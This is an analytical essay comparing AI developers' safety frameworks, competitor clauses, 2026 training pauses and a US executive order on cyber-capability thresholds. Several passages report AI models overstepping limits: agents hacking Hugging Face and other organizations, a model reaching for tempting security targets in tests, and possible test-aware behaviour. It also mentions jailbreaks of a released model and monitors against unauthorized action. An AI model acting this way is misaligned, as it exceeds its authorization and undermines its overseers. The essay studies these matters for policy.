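Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which says that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities but does not name the people or committees that hold them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes other parts of the update but calls this section thin and criticizes the continued reliance on internal judgment.

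Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. Reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has a role in choosing the company's board, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers see the parts of the report that the public does not, except where the law prevents it, and may publish their criticism.

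The timing of the outside review weakens it considerably. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive the report within a week of that approval and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive after the decision has been made. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. An outside firm will also check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

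The duty to bring in reviewers also depends on the AI research threshold, which Anthropic has had trouble defining. In July 2026 it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made that progress far faster than it would be without them. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers three times as productive while a shortage of chips slows everything else, leaving total progress unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as the doubling, so that test would not require an outside reviewer. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little sign of a runaway acceleration to come. That is a fair reason not to call the situation an emergency, but less clearly a reason to leave the judgment to insiders, since mistakes about the model would matter most when AI is heavily used in research.

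### Astra under OpenAI's framework

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for any danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed those abilities on 1 September and presented the evidence.

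OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

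Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it less clearly meets the threshold, which requires working attacks in "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples concern only a few. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the stricter reading. That supports self-assessment, or at least suggests that developers don't always interpret their own rules in the most convenient way.

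The label also restricted OpenAI less than the table might suggest. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development only until it has itself specified suitable safeguards. It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August, four days before it announced the classification. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, so the delay can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

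On 3 September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, which it called the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features, and planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI had declined to give a date for the broader release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

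The main safeguards are training the model to refuse, filters that look for misuse, and monitors that stop a task when the model seems to be acting without authorization. OpenAI reported two results in particular:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, Astra in none.

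A refusal rate of 91.5% is a big improvement, but it gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, eight of them would give about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. In practice, the filters and account checks would catch some of these attempts, which is why OpenAI uses several layers. The result on tempting targets is more encouraging, though a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

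OpenAI did not publish a minimum standard for safeguards with Astra's classification. It described two dangers that safeguards must cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorized action by the model itself, but did not say how low the remaining risk has to be or which refusal rate would have been too low for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had objected that the framework did not specify a level of assurance for safeguards and so was not much of a commitment. OpenAI worked out Astra's safeguards while preparing the launch and then judged them sufficient. They may well be, but nobody could have predicted from the 2025 text whether a model with these abilities would go on sale within days of its classification or be held back for a year.

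Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned that the system may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept either drawback if it expected to ignore its own threshold.

### The same model at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

If Google DeepMind had trained Astra, the model would very probably have reached the company's cyber threshold, because a model that breaks into hardened systems without human help surely gives attackers "sufficient uplift". The company would then have needed a safety case, and its unnamed governance function would have had to find the remaining risk acceptable before general release.

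Training could have continued throughout, because Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. It would have had to protect the model's weights at security level 2+, or decide that some other level was adequate. It recommends no higher level for cyber abilities because it expects automated defenses to limit the damage from a stolen model and stronger security to slow innovation. A limited release to trusted testers, like the one OpenAI arranged for the advanced features, might not have required the full capability assessment if the governance function considered the risk acceptable.

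A different rule might still have led to some internal restrictions. Google DeepMind has a lower threshold for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. For models above this threshold, the company periodically assesses the risk from high-risk internal uses and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. Skill at escaping a browser's sandbox is relevant to that assessment, but it does not establish whether a model would try to escape its developer's control.

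Under Anthropic's framework, Astra's cyber abilities alone would not have triggered any threshold. The threshold for misaligned models might have applied, since it covers models that can act with some autonomy and stealth and have wide access to sensitive systems. Astra's access would have depended on how Anthropic used it. When a model meets this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the model's abilities, its behavior, the monitoring and the overall risk in its published risk reports, but this does not commit the company to a delay.

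Anthropic could have held Astra back anyway. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it chooses, and it has other policies for risks outside this framework. But no customer, competitor or member of the public could have cited a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy and claimed that the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, which is convenient for the company because its Mythos Preview model did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated attack. The policy's changelog, which goes back to 2023, has no entry for adding or dropping a cyber threshold, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic removed one to make room for its own product. More likely, Anthropic wanted to limit the document to the few dangers it considered most catastrophic. But if rivals adopted the policy as a common standard, the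 omission would have the same effect whatever the reason for it.

So the same hacking skills would have led to a halt in development at OpenAI, a review before release at Google DeepMind, and perhaps a published analysis at Anthropic. OpenAI would have decided when its own halt could end. None of these frameworks is the strictest on everything. For example, Anthropic's numerical threshold for faster AI research is lower than OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case for some internal uses of research models. Any one of them would therefore be a slanted threshold if it bound all three companies.

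### Whether the companies moved their thresholds

A picture caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an article in the Singapore newspaper *The Business Times*, makes the much stronger claim that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them "as competitive pressures mounted". The caption gives no source. METR's list also has twelve companies, but that is weak evidence of a connection, and METR's comparison is about what the frameworks have in common. The figure of nine is best treated as unverified.

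The claim also combines three assertions, that the text changed, that the change made it more lenient, and that the motive was competitive. Anthropic publishes the fullest record of its amendments, and only some of them fit the claim.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses in following the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic had also promised that its tests would detect a dangerous ability before a model had grown by a factor of six, but in one area it had not designed them to ensure this. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin. Anthropic argued that the old deadline had led to rushed testing and that the science was too immature to support a precise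 margin. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic was relaxing requirements it had failed to meet.

In another amendment, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the revision minor and said that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little to that risk. An outsider cannot tell from the dates alone whether the security team had corrected an error or the company had adjusted the standard to what it could deliver in time.

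The clearest case of a developer raising a threshold is Anthropic's treatment of AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic set two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, and its remaining threshold for AI research requires a model that could replace the entire research staff or help double the pace of progress. Anthropic kept some protection below that level, because its threshold for misaligned models requires only a plausible chance of serious sabotage. It now also publishes risk reports every three to six months.

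Other amendments made the frameworks stricter. The same March 2025 revision added a threshold for help with state weapons programs. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework, which raised its recommended security against misuse and introduced lower thresholds for some dangers. If the caption's figure includes every company that changed its thresholds, it would include changes like these, which don't fit the description of a company giving way to competition.

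A developer can also move the warning level that comes before a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to give itself time to prepare. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in early 2025, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards in response. The current framework also lets the company raise an alert threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the main threshold. This is reasonable when the alert threshold was set too low, but it lets the people who most want a model released decide whether it was.

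It is harder to establish why a company changed its framework than what it changed, unless the company states its reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for the February 2026 rewrite, which made parts of the company's caution depend on other developers.

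## Clauses that let a developer lower its threshold when a rival does

A competitor clause lets a developer change its requirements because of what a rival does. It usually changes the protection the developer must have once a model crosses a capability threshold, or whether the developer will wait until that protection is ready. The threshold itself usually stays the same.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework considers what happens if another frontier developer develops or releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

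- OpenAI judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

A rival's careless release in biology would therefore not let OpenAI relax its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only systems that a rival releases. The framework itself also counts systems a rival has developed but not released, which would be much harder for outsiders to check. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

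The framework also lets rivals influence OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A rival's careless release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal change to its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but in this case it doesn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

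### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

That pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.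 Unlike OpenAI six months later, Anthropic did not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general pledge. It described a collective action problem in which a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that its previous policy had applied regardless of what other developers did, but that account omits the 2024 exception.

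Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The current policy replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The commitments don't cover the case in the last row.

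| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs, as far as it can tell |
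| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the situation that worries Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but it does not promise to. Its promises to delay also don't apply to a model whose only danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon, since such a model is not "highly capable" in this sense.

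The two companies also treat uncertainty about their rivals differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it can loosen its safeguards, so its original requirements stand if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are being careful, so it can continue if it doesn't know.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended some of its protections for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only some companies adopted them. It said the company's own adoption might depend on what other companies did, but set no conditions like OpenAI's. Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison into the threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, Meta could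 argue that its own fell below the threshold.

### How one release can lower everyone's standard

Suppose two firms, A and B, both promise to require security level 4 for a dangerous model. A breaks its promise and releases its model at level 3. B has a competitor clause, so it can now compare its security with A's level 3 instead of the level 4 it promised.

Suppose developers A and B both promised level 4 security, and A has dropped to level 3. Under OpenAI's wording, B must stay more protective than A. If security comes only in whole levels, B has to remain at level 4. If smaller differences count, B can drop to 3.1. A then can't use a similar clause to go lower, because B is still more protective, so the lowering stops with both firms about a level below what they promised. Without the requirement to stay more protective, B could drop to level 2, which would give A a reason to drop further,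 and so on.

The requirement works only if each firm judges its own safeguards accurately. Suppose each firm overrates its own by 0.2 levels and tries to stay 0.1 above the other. If A is at 3.0, B aims for 3.1 but ends up at 2.9. A sees B's 2.9, aims for 3.0 and ends up at 2.8. Each response lowers the standard by another 0.1, although each firm thinks it is the more careful one.

The condition on overall risk should stop B sooner. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a given model at level 4 and a 10% chance at level 3. With both firms at level 4, the chance that thieves steal at least one model in a year is about 4%. If A releases its model at level 3, the chance rises to 12%, and if B follows, it rises to 19%. B could hardly deny that an extra seven percentage points is a meaningful increase.

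But this condition becomes weaker as more firms lower their standards. With ten firms, nine of them already at level 3, the chance of at least one theft is about 62% if B stays at level 4 and 65% if it drops to level 3, so B can argue much more plausibly that dropping makes little difference. If all ten firms had stayed at level 4, the chance would have been 18%. A company that compares its own contribution with the risk others have already created can find that contribution small even when the combined effect is disastrous.

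Public notice gives customers, employees and officials a chance to object when a developer lowers its threshold, but it does not directly stop thresholds from falling. Every other firm with a similar clause also learns from the notice that a competitor has lowered its requirements.

OpenAI itself checks whether all of its conditions are met. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good outside testing is available. The public could see that OpenAI had announced a change, but it would need to know how well both companies' safeguards work to judge the other two conditions.

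Anthropic has a stronger internal check, because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, the report must compare its models and protections with competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The approval requirement gives two bodies outside management a chance to refuse, though they would still rely on the company's own analysis.

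### The lead argument and its limits

The main defence of these clauses is that stopping alone may only give the lead to a less careful firm. For example, a commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company if powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well when that company builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does.

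The conclusion follows if the estimates are right, but any company that considers itself the most careful can make the same calculation. If A and B each give themselves 80% and the other 60%, both will continue, and at least one of them is wrong. The calculation also leaves out options between racing and stopping, though a company with a three-month lead can delay for six weeks and still be ahead.

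The argument is also a stronger reason to keep training models than to weaken their safeguards. If B stops training, A may overtake it. If B keeps strong filters on a model it already sells, it may lose some customers, but the filters still prevent people from misusing that model. The distinction isn't perfect, because safeguards such as OpenAI's new monitoring use computing power and can slow a company down.

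Critics can object that competitor clauses let rivals set one another's thresholds. In the example, A changed the standard that B had to meet without persuading B, a regulator or anyone else that level 3 was safe enough. A company with no framework could do the same. The least careful developer would have the most influence over its rivals' thresholds, even if it didn't intend to.

A developer that lowers its threshold after a rival does also removes a reason for that rival to improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread because companies compete for employees. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This "race to the top" requires a visible difference between companies. If B lowers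 its security almost to A's level, A is less likely to lose candidates and customers who care about security.

Amodei says this pressure is strongest when the leading company applies it, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is a problem for the defence of competitor clauses, because a company that keeps going to preserve its good influence also gives its rivals a reason to keep going.

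### The pauses of 2026

Several events in 2026 gave the companies a chance to blame their rivals and carry on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

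OpenAI's competitors soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations. On 5 August Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave it internet access. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, though it could have argued that it was no more careless than other developers. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and at the end of the month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. In November OpenAI said it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its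 safety standards.

OpenAI made its safeguards stricter while its rivals were having similar accidents, which is the opposite of what the competitor clause permits. OpenAI said this came at "a real competitive cost". It has not quantified that cost, but its competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches.

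In the same statement, published on 30 November, OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, it would have had trouble using its own clause, which requires it to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

The clause may have mattered little for another reason. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 version when it placed Astra at that level. The decisions to pause seem to have depended more on the people in charge and the embarrassment of July than on any written rule about competitors.

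Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said the company needed at least six weeks to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he said that no incident had caused the delay, and that six weeks was substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

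Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has set another voluntary limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

Nothing in Anthropic's competitor commitments clearly required the delay. A race with companies a few months apart is close to the last row of the table, where Anthropic promises nothing. The company was therefore more cautious than its policy required, as OpenAI had been in the autumn. A short delay by one company was evidently feasible, which counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

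The year's events somewhat support the lead argument. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. That sacrifice was large but not fatal, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the six-week delay was announced. Tech Trenches points out that the company was joining major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued.

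### Can outsiders verify a delay?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened. Only the company's documents record the original November date, outsiders will not see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. The pause would then have been real, in that no new pretraining took place, but it would have barely disrupted the company's work.

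Some evidence suggests the delay was real. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October stock market filing that it had delayed a new model's pretraining for more than a month. Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Another commenter expected that an employee would expose a fake pause. Both arguments make an outright lie unlikely, but they are less useful for judging how much a real delay hurt Anthropic.

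Outsiders can verify a withheld release more easily than a delay in training. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, even if they cannot tell how much of the reason is safety. To check a delay in training, they would need the original schedule and records of how the company used its computers. An evaluator with an employee's access could see both. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but they finished before the month in which pretraining was originally due to start.

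Competitors need this information as much as the public does. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay didn't depend on rivals. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them are careful, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell. OpenAI could pause for good reasons and not trigger that promise, because Anthropic might have no way to confirm what OpenAI had done.

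## The 2026 US executive order and its classified government threshold

A government agency that tested every frontier developer's models could compare them directly, which the developers can't do for one another. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, moves US agencies toward that role. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets a classified threshold for a model's hacking ability. Developers have no legal duty to act if their models cross it.

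### What the order provides

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model". Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

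- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The same section rules out using any of this as authority to require a license, preclearance or permit. A later clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

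Most of the seven decisions in a release threshold are either secret or missing from the text.

| Decision | Under the order |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Where the line falls | Classified |
| How hard the testers try | Classified, if anyone has fixed it |
| Which safeguards follow | None specified |
| Who judges | The NSA director sets the line; "the Federal Government" decides with the developer whether a model meets it |
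| Who may amend the text | The agencies that maintain the benchmark, with no notice period |
| What happens on failure | The developer may offer the government access, and may release the model anyway |

The order sets a threshold but requires almost nothing when a model meets it. Its practical effect depends on what officials do with their access and how much pressure they can put on a developer that ignores their advice.

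Developers influenced the order before Trump signed it. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft had a 90-day window. An earlier unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the signed order's shorter window to a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation, so the executives' objections may not be the only reason for the change.

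### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the signing, and before the framework existed, the government used a much stronger power. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

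At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time.

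On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Press accounts of the suspension's length vary from two to three weeks. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the controls lasted 18 days.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

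The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That could be true even if the flaw was minor. But most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted. The company says government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

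To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick credits the company with agreeing to "proactively detect and address security risks". That wording is too vague for the next developer to know what it would have to do.

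The directive had imposed a release threshold but did not state what it was. Anthropic argued that if any narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because perfect safeguards don't appear to be possible. If that was the directive's standard, the objection is a good one. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

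It also began to write the missing standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it unlocks;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

On the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if other widely available models can already do the same thing. The score therefore depends on competitors' products, as does the baseline that worried Koessler and colleagues. If a rival released a model with weak filters, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 would then score lower. This comparison makes sense for deciding which bug to fix first, but it is more troubling as a guide to when a government should intervene, which Anthropic also hopes the framework will help to settle.

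### GPT-5.6 Sol and the case for one review

The administration soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The first release of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore resembled the staged release that the order describes, although the agencies still had a month to finish the framework. A request before general release is much less disruptive than a recall, but after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI had an obvious reason not to treat the request as optional.

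In July, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied for a single federal review that would also bind Meta and xAI. Their public positions were consistent with this. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that, on the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that strong regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers.

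Perhaps both companies wanted to be careful without falling behind competitors. A voluntary review puts the developer that volunteers at a disadvantage. Using the invented prices from the earlier example, a 30-day review would cost that developer about $214 million and give its rival about $86 million. A review that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage and cover dangerous models from companies that might otherwise decline to be reviewed.

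The Decoder says OpenAI's position probably reflects business interests as well as safety concerns, because mandatory reviews favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the US market. A developer that already submits its models would also spend little more under a mandatory rule, while a rival that doesn't would bear the full cost. This is close to the ideal case in Salop and Scheffman's theory.

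The commercial reading is less convincing for the two companies named, Meta and xAI. Both can afford a review, and xAI had already agreed to submit new models to the government. Asking a federal agency to do the testing also gives up some control over the result, and a company that wanted a slanted threshold would want to keep that control. However, Anthropic offered to contribute evaluations and tools "that the government can apply across the field". If the agencies accepted, they could end up testing Anthropic's competitors by Anthropic's idea of a good test.

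### From the August deadline to December

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it didn't publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House could have published it.

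Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither of these.
- It excludes open models, those whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
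- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Later testing gives more relevant results, because further training can change what a model does, but waiting for those results is more expensive when the product is ready to sell.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told the industry that they were considering extending the scheme to them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). This would make little difference to Chinese developers. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in Washington's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

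Companies that hadn't seen the document had to guess at the rules, and Semafor reported worries that they might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the companies shown the final version couldn't photograph or scan it, so they were relying largely on memory. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favored the large companies that had read the text.

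The advantage is probably small for now. Many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, so they lose little by not knowing how it works. A newcomer close to the frontier loses more, because it can't plan its launch, security and partnerships around rules its competitors have already seen and edited.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government released 132 pages in September, which the AI critic Gary Marcus considered only "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

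In December 2026 the order still appears to be in force, and the full text of the framework doesn't seem to be public. There is also no public list of covered models or participating companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that the NSA's deputy director didn't name the participants when he said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models. A later draft order would bring in a public-private body, and Congress is considering bills that would replace voluntary review with legal duties.

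### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's specialist testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the government access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made agreements with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't require the government to publish its results and didn't include every frontier developer.

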